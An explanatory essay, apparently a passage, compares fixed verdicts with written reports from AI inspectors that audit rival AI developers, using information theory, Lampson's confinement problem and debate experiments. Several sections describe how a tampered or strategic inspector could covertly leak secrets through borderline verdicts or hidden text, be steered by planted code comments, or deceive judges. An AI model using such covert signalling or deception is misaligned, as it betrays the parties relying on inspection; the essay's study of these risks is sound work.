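# Fixed Verdicts or Written Reports: What an AI Inspector of AI Development Should Be Allowed to Say

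## What would an AI inspector do, and what could it send out?

An AI inspector is an AI system that reads one party's confidential records of AI development to answer another party's questions about whether that development follows a rule. The party with the questions, called the inspecting party, may be a rival state, a regulator or another company. The inspected party is the developer whose code, data and logs the inspector reads, or the state behind that developer. So far, such inspectors exist in design papers and small prototypes.

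The inspector can send out either an enumerated verdict or a free-text report. An enumerated verdict is one answer from a short list the parties agreed on beforehand, such as "compliant", "violation", "cannot determine" or "error". A free-text report gives findings and reasons in ordinary language, and its contents aren't limited to a preset list.

### Why the inspector has to read secrets

Coarse measurements of a data centre might be enough to check a cap on the total computation in a training run. Most of the rules now under discussion are harder to check. Cankaya's working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, lists some that the United States and China might agree on: keeping the written reasoning of AI systems readable, registering models during and after training, and deploying only models on an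 approved list. Cankaya expects totals and averages to reveal little about compliance with rules like these, because the evidence is in the code and the logs.

Partial access doesn't solve the problem either. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an inspector missing some of the relevant facts may pass a system that breaks the rules. The paper's remedy is to give the inspector everything that bears on compliance, including short-lived records such as logs.

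Each side has reasons to dislike this. The inspecting party fears that it will hold back while the other side cheats. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he did not know, because China might not pause. The inspected party fears theft. In the worst case Cankaya plans for, the inspecting state works closely with its own companies and wants the other side's model weights, code and training data.

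Arms control has had this problem for a century. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that a deal has to be transparent enough for the monitoring side to detect cheating, and must not reveal so much that the monitored side becomes less secure. Often no level of access does both. They formalise this as a bargaining game in which state B may secretly invest in arms and state A may watch. If B stays closed to inspection, A catches an investment with probability $\tau_c$, by way of spies and satellites. A deal on those terms holds if and only if

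$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,[W_n^B - V_p^B]$$

The right side is B's temptation to cheat. An investment costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it succeeds, B can expect $W_n^B$ from a conflict, compared with the $V_p^B$ it would get if the deal collapsed. The left side is what B stands to lose. It is $S$, the value that the two sides save by not racing, times the chance that B's cheating is discovered, either because A detects it or because the new weapons appear. The factor $\delta$ discounts the future.

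When $\tau_c$ is too low, B can open itself to inspection and raise the chance of detection to $\tau_o$. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see where a base is weak. This may worsen B's prospects in a conflict and improve A's, perhaps enough that one of them would do better to leave the deal.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had nothing to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. They also find it between the world wars, when Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count from outside. Compliance with a rule about training code can't be checked from outside in this way, since the violation may be one line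 in a configuration file.

In this model's terms, an AI inspector with restricted output is an attempt to raise $\tau_o$ while leaving B's prospects in a conflict roughly unchanged. However, Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss cheating but never produces a false accusation, and nobody should assume that of an AI system reading a large codebase.

Inspectors in bilateral agreements are usually not neutral. *Who Watches?*, a study of inspection in past arms control, counts 61 compliance mechanisms in such agreements, and in 58 of them the parties inspect each other. A human inspector from the other side leaves with whatever he or she remembers. An operator can erase an AI inspector's memory after the inspection and limit what it sends out, which is the main argument for using one.

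### Secure enclaves and attestation

That case depends on where the program runs. If it runs on the inspecting party's computers, the inspected party has already handed over its secrets. If it runs on the inspected party's computers, the inspecting party cannot be sure that the agreed program ran. The standard solution is a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory no outsider can read, not even the machine's owner. The parties agree on a program, load it into the enclave and feed it the confidential records, and only the program's output comes out. An article in Lawfare describes a demonstration of this principle by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which the participants could all inspect code before running it on private data from several organisations.

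A distant party can learn what is running in the enclave through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that a particular program, and no other, is there. *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, a talk on the subject, describes the steps. The chip computes a cryptographic hash of the enclave's memory, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the memory changes. It signs the fingerprint with keys that anyone can trace back to the chip's maker, such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. A checking service, which the inspecting party may run itself, receives the signed fingerprint and can compare it with that of the program both parties examined beforehand. If the two match, the agreed inspector is running with the agreed instructions.

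Attestation does not show that the inspector's judgement is right. The correct model, correctly loaded, can still misread a function or obey an instruction planted in a code comment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes AI review of code at high-risk organisations, raises the concern that the reviewing AI might be open to manipulation, try to sabotage the verification or lack the skill. Attestation rules out none of these problems, and it does not show that the inspected party supplied all of its records. The Lawfare article argues that people can check code down to the byte and prove it correct for its purpose, which no one can do with a human inspector. This is fair for the ordinary software around a language model, but the model itself consists of billions of numbers, and checking every byte of them does not tell a person how the model will judge a given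 training log.

The hardware has limits as well. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents any service that runs its models inside enclaves. An inspector in an enclave would therefore have to be a model with public weights or one supplied by special arrangement with a developer. Rival states face a deeper problem, because attestation requires trust in the chip's maker. Cankaya doubts that rivals will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, or their own. He proposes putting at least three separate computers in a guarded, disconnected room on the inspected party's premises, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. All receive the same inputs, and nothing leaves the room unless their outputs agree. This arrangement already favours short outputs, because different machines can easily produce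 the same verdict but will rarely write the same paragraph.

### From "first" and "second" to an inspector

The idea of using a model as a go-between with a tightly limited vocabulary is recent. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, January 2025) starts from a classic cryptography puzzle in which two people want to know which of them is richer without disclosing how much they have. In the Google researchers' version, the two people agree on a model, a prompt, a limit on inputs (two whole numbers of fixed size) and a limit on outputs (the word "first" or "second"). The model has to forget everything afterwards.

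The proposal is meant for questions that nobody can write down as a precise calculation, unlike the millionaires' puzzle, which cryptographers solved in the 1980s without any AI. One of its worked examples is close to an AI inspector. In it, a regulator wants to know whether a company handles customers' private data safely, for instance whether it stores passwords unencrypted. A model reads the company's code and database and may answer only "YES" or "NO".

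Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than those of a cryptographic protocol, which comes with a proof. The parties have to rely on the model being capable and its surroundings being secure. Secrets can also leak through side channels, such as the time a computation takes. When the researchers asked a light Google model from 2024 to check colourings of a thousand small random graphs, it was right in only 35 per cent of cases. Its "yes" was usually correct, but it recognised just 14 per cent of the valid colourings. Those figures are now out of date. The same model more often wrote a correct program for the check, so a sensible inspector might leave exact questions to ordinary code and use its own judgement for the rest.

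The designs of 2026 apply the idea to AI development, but they differ in how much the inspector may disclose. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, lets an auditing model answer only true, false, unsure or error. Cankaya asks for a disclosure "in a pre-agreed format", which by default contains only the fingerprints of the records the inspector checked or, if it finds a breach, of the suspicious ones. He also describes a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector reads measurements such as a chip's power use and memory traffic, then returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals it relied on. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes releasing only findings relevant to compliance, such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". That sentence is meant to protect the developer's secrets, but it would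 tell a rival that the developer has a new training algorithm.

### An invented case

The case that follows is made up, in all its details, and the later sections return to it.

Two rival states have agreed that automated graders may not read a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scores well. Automated graders, often AI models themselves, give many of the scores. The chain of thought is the working a model writes out before it answers, and the people who supervise the model read it to see what the model is doing. If a grader reads it too, training may teach the model to write working that scores well, and the supervisors can no longer rely on it. The rule resembles the first one on Cankaya's list but is narrower.

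The inspecting party is an agency of one state, and the inspected party is a developer in the other. The AI inspector reads one quarter's training code and logs. It finds every place where the code calls a grader, traces what text the grader receives, and checks whether an earlier step has removed the chain of thought. It then compares this with the logs, because a setting chosen when the code is run can override what the code appears to do. At the end, it may give one of four answers (compliant, violation, cannot determine, error) or write a report of up to 800 tokens, which is roughly 600 English words.

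The developer wants to keep three things secret: its reward design (what the graders score and how much each score counts), its data mixture (the kinds of task in the training run and their proportions), and the model's architecture. The rule doesn't concern any of them, but the inspector can't avoid seeing confidential information, because the graders' code is a large part of the reward design and the logs are full of tasks.

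Suppose that the inspector finds a breach. The enumerated verdict is one word:

> Violation.

A free-text report on the same evidence might contain this passage:

> An edit to a shared function deleted the step that removes chain of thought from transcripts, so from 4 to 13 May the grader for long coding tasks received full transcripts, including chain of thought. The other eleven graders received only final answers. The affected run trained the smaller of two mixture-of-experts models, and 40 per cent of its tasks were synthetic bug repairs. The coding grader's score made up 0.3 of the reward, and unit tests made up the other 0.7.

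The agency learns from the verdict that the developer broke the rule at some point in the quarter, but not how long the breach lasted or whether anyone intended it. The developer has revealed almost nothing beyond the breach itself, since a choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information.

The agency learns from the report that the breach was short, affected one grader of twelve and looks like an accident, which all matters for how it should respond. But the report also reveals part of each thing the developer wanted to hide: the type of model, the existence of a second, larger one, the share of synthetic bug repairs and the weights in the reward. Most of these details are in the middle sentence, which the agency does not need and a careful inspector would leave out. The opening sentence is harder to edit, because a reader can't understand how the breach happened without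 knowing about the shared function, and even the phrase "long coding tasks" gives a competitor new information.

If the developer had kept the rule, the report would be even harder to justify. A verdict of "compliant" would reveal nothing the developer wants to keep secret. A written argument for the same conclusion would have to cover all twelve graders, because the developer would have broken the rule if even one of them read the chain of thought. Describing what each grader receives would partly reveal how the developer trains its models.

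## How much can a verdict leak, and how much can a report?

The two-bit limit on a four-way verdict comes from counting the possible answers. Write $S$ for the developer's confidential records and $X$ for what the inspector sends out, and suppose that $X$ can take $k$ values. The information about $S$ that a reader can get from $X$ is

$$I(S;X) \;=\; H(X) - H(X\mid S) \;\le\; H(X) \;\le\; \log_2 k$$

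Here $H(X)$, the entropy of the output, measures in bits how uncertain the reader is about what the inspector will send. $H(X\mid S)$ is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the records. It is never negative, so leaving it out cannot make the total smaller. The last step holds because a reader is most uncertain when all $k$ values are equally likely. With four values, the limit is 2 bits.

This limit, the output's leakage capacity, is the most information the output could carry. It is the same whether the inspector is honest, is incompetent or has been secretly retrained by a rival.

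A guessing argument gives the same limit. Suppose a rival wants to guess the developer's reward design. Without seeing the verdict, it could pick one of the four possible answers at random and reason as if the inspector had sent that answer. Its pick would match the real verdict a quarter of the time, so its chance of guessing the design without the verdict is at least a quarter of its chance with it. A four-way verdict can therefore at most quadruple the rival's chance of guessing correctly, for example from one in a million to four in a million.

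The amount that can leak grows with each question. Forty answers from a list of four have $4^{40} = 2^{80}$ possible combinations, so they carry at most 80 bits, the cap Rowstron calculates for a forty-question session. He argues that this is too little to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit key. That is right for one session, but four sessions could carry 320 bits, so the budget has to cover everything the two parties ever ask. Some valuable secrets are also small. A grader's weight, given as a whole percentage, has 101 possible values, so 80 bits are just enough to reveal the weights of all twelve graders in the invented case.

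### How much fluent text carries

A free-text report has far more possible values than a fixed verdict. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, put a typical model's vocabulary at 100,000 tokens. Each token can therefore carry up to $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, and an 800-token report can carry up to about 13,300 bits. But nearly all 800-token sequences are gibberish, which anyone reading the report would notice.

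Fluent text carries less information per character than random text because a reader can partly predict each word from the ones before. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next character of a passage and estimated that each character of English carries about 1 bit. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry 4.8 bits.

Language models can now do the guessing. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, gave 925 Reddit stories to the open model Llama 3.3 70B and recorded the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. These probabilities gave an average of 3.7 bits per token (2.56 nats, the unit used in the paper). At three to four characters per token, this is close to Shannon's estimate. The average was lower for children's stories and higher for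 modern poetry.

An inspector's report would probably be more predictable than fiction, although its dates, names and numbers would not be. Ordinary web pages may be a better comparison. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested 77 public models on pages collected in August 2026, and the best model needed 0.638 bits per byte. If a token is about four bytes long, that is roughly 2.6 bits per token. Such measurements tend to be too high, since a better model would need fewer bits for the same text. The floor they use when fitting their curves corresponds to about 1.8 bits per token.

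A reasonable working assumption is that an inspector's report carries 2.5 bits per token, so an 800-token report carries 2,000 bits, a thousand times as much as the verdict. This estimate is for ordinary-looking prose. An inspector could leak more by writing strange but readable sentences, and the only firm limit is 13,300 bits.

Text that language models write themselves is even more predictable. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures this with a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a reader just as uncertain. Its base-2 logarithm is the entropy in bits per token. When models answered science and mathematics questions, the branching factor was between 1.23 and 1.35, so there was hardly any choice about the next token. For stories, one model's branching factor was 4.05 before its developers trained it to follow instructions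 and between 2.17 and 2.35 after common forms of that training.

| Text | Bits a token | Bits in 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any sequence of tokens | 16.6 | 13,300 |
| Fiction by people (Zhong and colleagues) | 3.7 | 2,950 |
| Web pages (Ravanbakhsh and colleagues) | 2.55 | 2,040 |
| Working assumption for a report | 2.5 | 2,000 |
| Stories by trained models (Yang and colleagues) | 1.12–1.23 | 890–990 |
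| Models' answers to exam questions (Yang and colleagues) | 0.30–0.43 | 240–350 |

The figures in the last two rows, from Yang and colleagues, measure how uncertain the next token is to somebody who has the model's prompt. An AI inspector's prompt would include the developer's records, which the agency hasn't seen, so the agency would find the report much more surprising than the inspector does. That extra surprise is largely what the agency learns about the records, so these low figures don't show that 2,000 bits is far too high for a report. They are a better guide to how much freedom an honest inspector has in its wording once the facts are settled. That may be a few hundred bits, though the models in these tests are old and the settings excluded the least likely tokens.

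### Three kinds of leak

The total of 2,000 bits doesn't distinguish between what the agency needs to know and what the developer strongly wants to keep secret. A report can reveal secrets openly, through what a skilled reader infers, or through covert encoding.

A report sometimes has to disclose something openly to explain its finding, as when it mentions the shared function in the invented case. Careful phrasing can't avoid this, so if the function is secret, the two parties have to decide whether the explanation is worth the disclosure.

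Inference is harder to control because each detail may look harmless by itself. In the example report, the coding grader received full transcripts while the other eleven graders received only final answers. A competitor may conclude that the developer scores the intermediate steps of long coding tasks but only the results of everything else. This is a substantial part of the reward design, which the report never states directly. The dates also show that the run lasted at least ten days, so anyone who can estimate the size of the data centre can estimate the run's minimum cost.

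The bound $\log_2 k$ also covers what a reader can infer, however much they knew beforehand. But background knowledge changes how useful those bits are. A rival that has narrowed the developer's architecture down to two candidates needs only one more bit to identify it, and the phrase "mixture-of-experts" in a report may supply that bit. Anyone editing the report before release would have to know what the rival knows to predict this.

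Covert encoding hides a message in the choice among outputs that look equally proper. Norelli and Bronstein show that a language model can hide a message inside fluent text exactly as long as the message itself. The developer could therefore read every line of a report before its release, object to none of it and still lose a secret. An honest inspector has no reason to do this, so the danger depends on whether somebody has tampered with the inspector or trained it to send hidden messages, or whether it has aims of its own.

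A verdict leaves much less room for covert encoding than a report does, partly because it is short and partly because the facts usually support just one of the four answers. An inspector that wants to signal something else then has to give a wrong answer, whereas a report can be accurate in every sentence and still carry a hidden message. A verdict can still carry one in a borderline case, where "violation" and "cannot determine" are both defensible.

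### Whoever writes the question chooses the bit

Small verdicts can still leak a secret, because the bound limits only how many bits come out, and the question determines which ones. A questioner can ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on, and learn a key of $L$ bits after $L$ questions, even though every reply is on the permitted list. Rowstron calls an inspector misused in this way a "Boolean Oracle".

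Questions about a training run can reveal a secret less conspicuously than a question about an encryption key, which few developers would overlook. Suppose the agency may word its own questions and asks whether synthetic bug repairs make up more than half of the tasks. If the answer is no, it asks whether they make up more than a quarter, and so on. Seven yes-or-no answers fix the share to the nearest percentage point. An answer can also confirm something the question presupposes. If the agency asks, "Did any grader with more than 30 per cent of the reward read the chain of thought?", it seems to be checking the rule, but the answer "violation" also shows that such a grader exists.

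In Rowstron's design, the questioner picks each question based on the previous answer. This doesn't raise the 80-bit cap, but it makes it much easier to use those bits to learn something valuable. The parties therefore have to agree on the question as well as the possible answers, preferably before the inspector sees any records. For example, "Did any automated grader receive chain of thought during reinforcement learning this quarter?" follows the wording of the rule and contains nothing about the developer. The agency loses some flexibility, since it can't pursue something unexpected unless the agreement also lists follow-up questions.

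A verdict on a fixed question usually carries much less than 2 bits. If the agency is 94 per cent sure that the developer is compliant and gives each of the other three answers a 2 per cent chance, the verdict carries only 0.42 bits on average. An unlikely answer carries more, and "violation" would carry 5.6 bits. The parties wanted that information to be revealed, because the purpose of the inspection is to detect a breach. But a short answer can also reveal an unlikely and important fact that has nothing to do with the rule.

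### Lampson's bill

Computer scientists have worried for half a century about what small outputs can leak. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on his own confidential data. The program has to process the data but must not pass any of it on to the program's owner. Lampson calls preventing this the confinement problem. A program that does its job badly gives the customer wrong results as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

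Lampson lists the ways a program could leak a customer's data. A program with a memory can store the data and hand it over later, so a confined program must be memoryless. It can write a file that its owner reads, or send the owner a message. It can also use what he calls covert channels, which nobody designed for communication, such as its effect on how fast the computer runs. Finally, the owner has to receive a bill for the program's services, and the program could encode the data in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes further measures.

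An AI inspector fits this description closely. The developer is the customer, the inspector is the program, and the agency takes the owner's place. The verdict is a bill in a very restricted form. (Timing and formatting can leak as well, as Lampson's covert channels do.)

Lampson's full remedy is masking, in which the customer determines everything that goes into the channel. For the bill, the customer calculates the amount from published prices, and the owner accepts or refuses it. Masking doesn't work for a verdict, because a developer that wrote its own verdict for the agency to accept or refuse would be certifying itself, which is what the inspection was supposed to replace. The case for the enumerated verdict therefore depends on a less demanding alternative that Lampson mentions, which is to accept some leakage and limit its amount.

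### Why a bound on bits need not bound harm

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a limit on the amount of leakage may give much less protection than it appears to. He accepts the limit but disputes the inference that if only a few bits can get out, only a little harm can result.

He argues that people make that step because they assume the sender is an ordinary program. Such a program, if it leaks through its bill, does not select the most damaging part of the customer's data, so a few bits would be an arbitrary fragment of a large record. A strategic program, one that can reason about what its owner wants, would look for a short fact with large consequences, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and send only that.

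Schroeder de Witt argues that the owner could understand a lone bit without further bits to explain it, because the two sides can rely on what they already have in common. People who can't communicate often manage to pick the same meeting place, because each expects the other to find it the obvious choice. Economists call such choices Schelling points. If sender and receiver both know which fact about the customer matters most, they don't need to discuss which question the bit answers. The channel has to carry only the answer, in the extreme case a single bit. He cites studies in which language models converge on the obvious choice in coordination games, but also notes preliminary work suggesting that success depends on shared materials, repeated contact and common knowledge.

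Schroeder de Witt agrees up to a point that this is ordinary data compression with a shared codebook, and adds that classical confinement always allowed for clever codes. His concern is that the sender chooses what to keep according to the damage it will do. An existing field, quantitative information flow, already measures leaks by their usefulness to an adversary, so he does not claim to have discovered that a leak's harm can be out of proportion to its size. In that field's models, the analyst specifies in advance what the adversary finds useful, whereas here the communicating programs may discover it themselves.

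He expects the problem to arise with AI systems that learn their behaviour, because nobody can write down a complete specification of what they will do and check them against it. A more capable overseer is better at finding and narrowing channels, but this gain is partly offset because more capable senders make better use of whatever is left. An overseer might also pose as the intended receiver to see whether the sender responds, but this fails once AI systems can authenticate their messages to one another.

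For an argument from few bits to little harm to go through, at least one of these conditions has to hold:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. Sender and receiver do not share enough background to settle on the same damaging fact without discussing it.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most damaging fact available to them.

Ordinary restrictions on output often satisfy the capacity condition when harm is spread over many bits of a record, and the old reasoning is then sound. They rarely satisfy it when the harm depends on one yes-or-no fact, because such a fact has at most 1 bit of entropy, and an unlikely one has less. A fact with a 2 per cent chance of being true has only 0.14 bits, and even a channel with slightly less capacity than that could convey most of it. As Schroeder de Witt recognises, protecting the fact would require a channel that carries almost no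 information about it, which is close to having no channel.

His note makes a conceptual argument, with no theorem or experiment of its own, and how often real systems would behave this way is an open question. But its criticism seems correct, because a developer that accepts an inspector on the grounds that "it's only two bits" has not yet shown that the inspector is safe.

### Two bits in the invented case

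Full descriptions of the developer's reward design, data mixture and architecture would take thousands of bits, and the weights of the twelve graders alone take about 80. Even a corrupt inspector would need ten years to send those weights if it could give only one verdict a quarter. Verdicts therefore comfortably meet the capacity condition for secrets of this size, and the developer does not need to trust the inspector's intentions. An inspector that writes quarterly reports could send the weights in its first report, with more than 1,900 bits to spare.

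Suppose the secret is that the developer has a second, larger model. The rival state thinks this about as likely as not, and would speed up its own programme if it were sure. Confirming it takes only 1 bit, and the verdict can carry 2. Those 2 bits can at most quadruple the rival's chance of guessing a secret, which makes little difference if the chance is one in a million, but a rival that starts from even odds needs only to double its chance to be certain. An inspector working for the rival could answer "cannot determine" when the true answer was "compliant", and the agency would take this to mean that the larger model exists. To the developer it would look like an honest failure to reach a conclusion. Allowing only two answers wouldn't solve the problem, because they can still carry 1 bit.

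So for this fact the developer must rely on one of the other two conditions. The shared-background condition looks weak, because anybody who follows AI development would guess that the existence of a larger model is what to signal. Erasing the inspector's memory after each inspection helps somewhat, because it keeps the inspector from building a private code with the agency over the years, but it could also have learned a code in training. That leaves the condition that the inspector isn't strategic, and attestation can't show that the agreed model has no hidden loyalties. If the parties run the model on several machines, as Cankaya proposes, they can detect tampering with one of them, but a model that had learned to signal would give the same misleading answer on all of them.

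A report also fails in this situation, and fails worse, because it has room for the fact about the larger model and much else. An inspector trying to send a signal wouldn't even have to give a false finding. In the invented case, the honest report openly mentions the larger model.

A verdict therefore keeps its full advantage over a report when the inspector is honest and the question is fixed. The agency learns the finding, and the developer avoids both the explicit disclosures and the inferences that an explanation would allow. If the inspector is dishonest, a verdict still protects large secrets such as code, model weights and training recipes, but not a single yes-or-no fact that a rival already half suspects. For a fact like that, the developer needs some independent reason to believe that the inspector won't signal it.

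## What does an explanation add to a verdict?

A developer that allows a free-text report gives up far more than one that allows only a verdict, so the agency should know how it would use the reasons. Suppose the agency receives the passage about the edited function in the invented case.

The report's recipient can try to check the finding, since the passage names an edit, a period and a grader. It can ask the developer to produce the edit, or have another inspector read only that function. The explanation also helps the developer, who can point to the mistake if the inspector has misread the code. If the report said only "violation", the developer could do little except deny the charge.

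The passage also helps the agency decide what to ask next. Once it learns that one of the twelve graders read the chain of thought for ten days, it will want to ask who noticed and whether the developer has since released the model. With only a one-word verdict, it would have to search the whole quarter again, one closed question at a time, and every answer would use up part of the leakage budget.

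The agency's response should depend on how the breach happened. An engineer might delete a step by mistake while tidying a shared function, or might cheat by routing the chain of thought to a grader and altering the logs to hide it. The correct verdict in both cases is "violation". The parties could add "accidental violation" to the list of verdicts, but they can only add distinctions they foresee.

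A written report can include important facts that nobody thought to ask about. Suppose the developer removes the chain of thought from every transcript, as the rule requires, but first has another model summarise it, and the graders read the summaries. "Compliant" may be the right answer to the agreed question, even though the developer has defeated the rule's purpose. An inspector that writes freely could mention the summaries. The developer would object, with some justification, that it had agreed to an inspection of one rule, not a general search.

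The agency also has to defend its actions to people who had no part in choosing the inspector, such as ministers, courts and allied governments. Some may trust an unexplained verdict, but others will want to know what the developer did.

All of this assumes that the explanation is accurate. If the inspector misread a function, a follow-up question about it wastes time, and a sanction based on the misreading punishes an innocent developer. Checking is the most important use of an explanation because it is the only one that makes a finding more likely to be true.

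### How often is a "violation" correct?

Take an inspector that detects 90 per cent of violations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of compliant cases, and suppose that 2 per cent of all cases are violations. (These figures are made up.) A thousand inspections would then include 20 violations, of which the inspector catches 18, and 980 compliant cases, of which it wrongly flags 49. Of its 67 "violation" verdicts, only 18 are right:

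$$P(\text{violation}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{0.02\times 0.90}{0.02\times 0.90 + 0.98\times 0.05} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 27\%$$

The inspector is fairly accurate, but compliant cases are so common that even a low false-alarm rate produces more mistaken flags than correct ones.

Suppose a second inspector of the same quality, whose errors are independent of the first's, examines the 67 flagged cases. On average it confirms 16.2 of the 18 real violations and 2.45 of the 49 false alarms, so a finding that both inspectors support is right about 87 per cent of the time. Each flag multiplies the odds of a violation by $0.90/0.05 = 18$. The odds start at 1 to 49, rise to 18 to 49 after one flag, and reach 324 to 49 after two. However, requiring both inspectors to agree reduces the share of violations caught from 90 to 81 per cent.

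The improvement depends heavily on independence. Suppose the second inspector simply repeats the first one's answer in a share $c$ of cases and judges afresh in the rest. The chance that a confirmed finding is right is then

$$\frac{18\,[c+0.9(1-c)]}{18\,[c+0.9(1-c)]+49\,[c+0.05(1-c)]}$$

With $c=0$ this gives 87 per cent. The figure drops to 70 per cent if the second inspector copies in one case out of ten, and to 40 per cent if it copies in half of all cases. Two copies of one model, reading the same files with the same instructions, may share many of their mistakes.

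The same reasoning applies to an explanation. An inspector could reach its verdict and then write a defence of it that draws on nothing else, for example "the developer's handling of grader inputs did not meet the requirement". If the text depends on the records only through the verdict, then

$$P(\text{violation}\mid\text{verdict, text}) = P(\text{violation}\mid\text{verdict})$$

and the finding is still right only 27 per cent of the time, however well the inspector writes. A passage that names a function and a date is different, because somebody can look at the function and find that the step was never deleted. This may even be a better test than a second full inspection, since it is easier to read one function correctly than a whole quarter's code.

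An explanation adds much less to a verdict of "compliant". The inspector in this example gives that verdict 933 times in a thousand and is wrong in only two of them, so checking those verdicts would correct very few errors. These are also the cases where a written argument would reveal the most. But the 90 per cent detection rate may not hold against a developer that is deliberately hiding something, and more of the "compliant" verdicts would then be wrong.

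A second inspector inside the enclave could use the reasons to check the finding, then release only its own verdict and not the reasons themselves. But agency officials who want to judge the finding for themselves have to rely on what somebody else tells them about code they can't read.

### Judging a text that the judge cannot read

Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 put people in nearly this position. The language models used are long out of date, but the set-up is closer to an inspection than in most later work.

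Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, gave judges a difficult question about a science-fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story itself, which was about 6,300 tokens long. In a debate, two people who had the story argued for opposite answers. In a "consultancy", the judge questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debaters and advisers could include short quotations, which the software verified as exact. Most of the 19 participants were competitive student debaters.

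Judges chose the right answer in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies. Advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In about half of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

The judges needed surprisingly little of the story, since debaters quoted only 3.5 per cent of it on average, or about a thousand characters. At Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character, those quotations carry about a thousand bits, half the capacity assumed earlier for an 800-token report, not counting the debaters' arguments.

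When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78 per cent against 80). GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, and judges did better when it was lying than when it was telling the truth. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the models more skilful by generating sixteen drafts of each argument and choosing the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the question and the answers, 78 per cent with one adviser and 88 per cent with a debate. Language models acting as judges scored 48, 54 and 76 per cent in the same three conditions.

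More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, since the side with the right answer gained more, but more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing AI, summarises Khan and colleagues as finding that judges were more inclined to agree with stronger advisers.

These accuracies allow a rough estimate of what a human reader would add to the inspector in the earlier example. The table assumes that a judge reviews all 67 flagged cases and makes errors at the rates found in the experiments. With one adviser, judges accepted 40 per cent of wrong answers. Their accuracy with honest advisers is taken as 88 per cent, which is inferred from the overall figure by assuming that half the advisers were honest.

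| Review of the 67 flagged cases | Real violations upheld (of 18) | False alarms upheld (of 49) | Upheld findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| One human adviser (Michael and colleagues) | 15.8 | 19.6 | 45% |
| Two human debaters (Michael and colleagues) | 15.1 | 7.8 | 66% |
| Two AI debaters (Khan and colleagues) | 15.8 | 5.9 | 73% |
| Independent second inspection | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |

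The exact figures are a poor guide to AI inspection because the judges were answering questions about stories, and both answers were equally likely to be right. The dishonest advisers were also trying to deceive, whereas an inspector that raises a false alarm may simply be mistaken and willing to show all its evidence. But the ranking is plausible. A one-sided explanation helps somewhat, and helps more if someone who can read the same records has a reason to attack it.

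When the finding is "violation", the developer is such an opponent, because it knows its own code and wants to be cleared. When the finding is "compliant", the developer has no reason to object and the agency has no access, so the parties would need a second model to argue the other side.

### Quotations did more than arguments

Khan and colleagues also varied what the experts could send the judge, using GPT-4-Turbo for both roles. The judge was most accurate when it received only verified quotations, and less accurate when it also received arguments. It did worst with arguments alone, because an expert on the wrong side could then make things up. The researchers expect that useful forms of debate will need evidence the judge can verify.

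For an inspector, the equivalent of a quotation tool would be simple code in the enclave that checks each extract against the developer's records and marks it as genuine. In the invented case, the deleted line and the date of the edit would support the finding better than a paragraph of reasoning, and would reveal nothing about the weights in the reward. But extracts are also the most direct way to disclose a secret, because they are the developer's own words. A genuine extract can also mislead if the inspector leaves out a following line that restores the deleted step elsewhere.

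### What later experiments found

An inspector's free-text report is a form of consultancy, in which a single adviser presents an answer to a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares everyday use of AI to consultancy, because a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. One objection is that the early experiments made consultancy look worse than it is by forcing the adviser to lie half of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids this problem. A stronger model proposes an answer, and a critic with no assigned side checks it for a weaker judge. The paper compares this with giving the judge the same answer without the critic.

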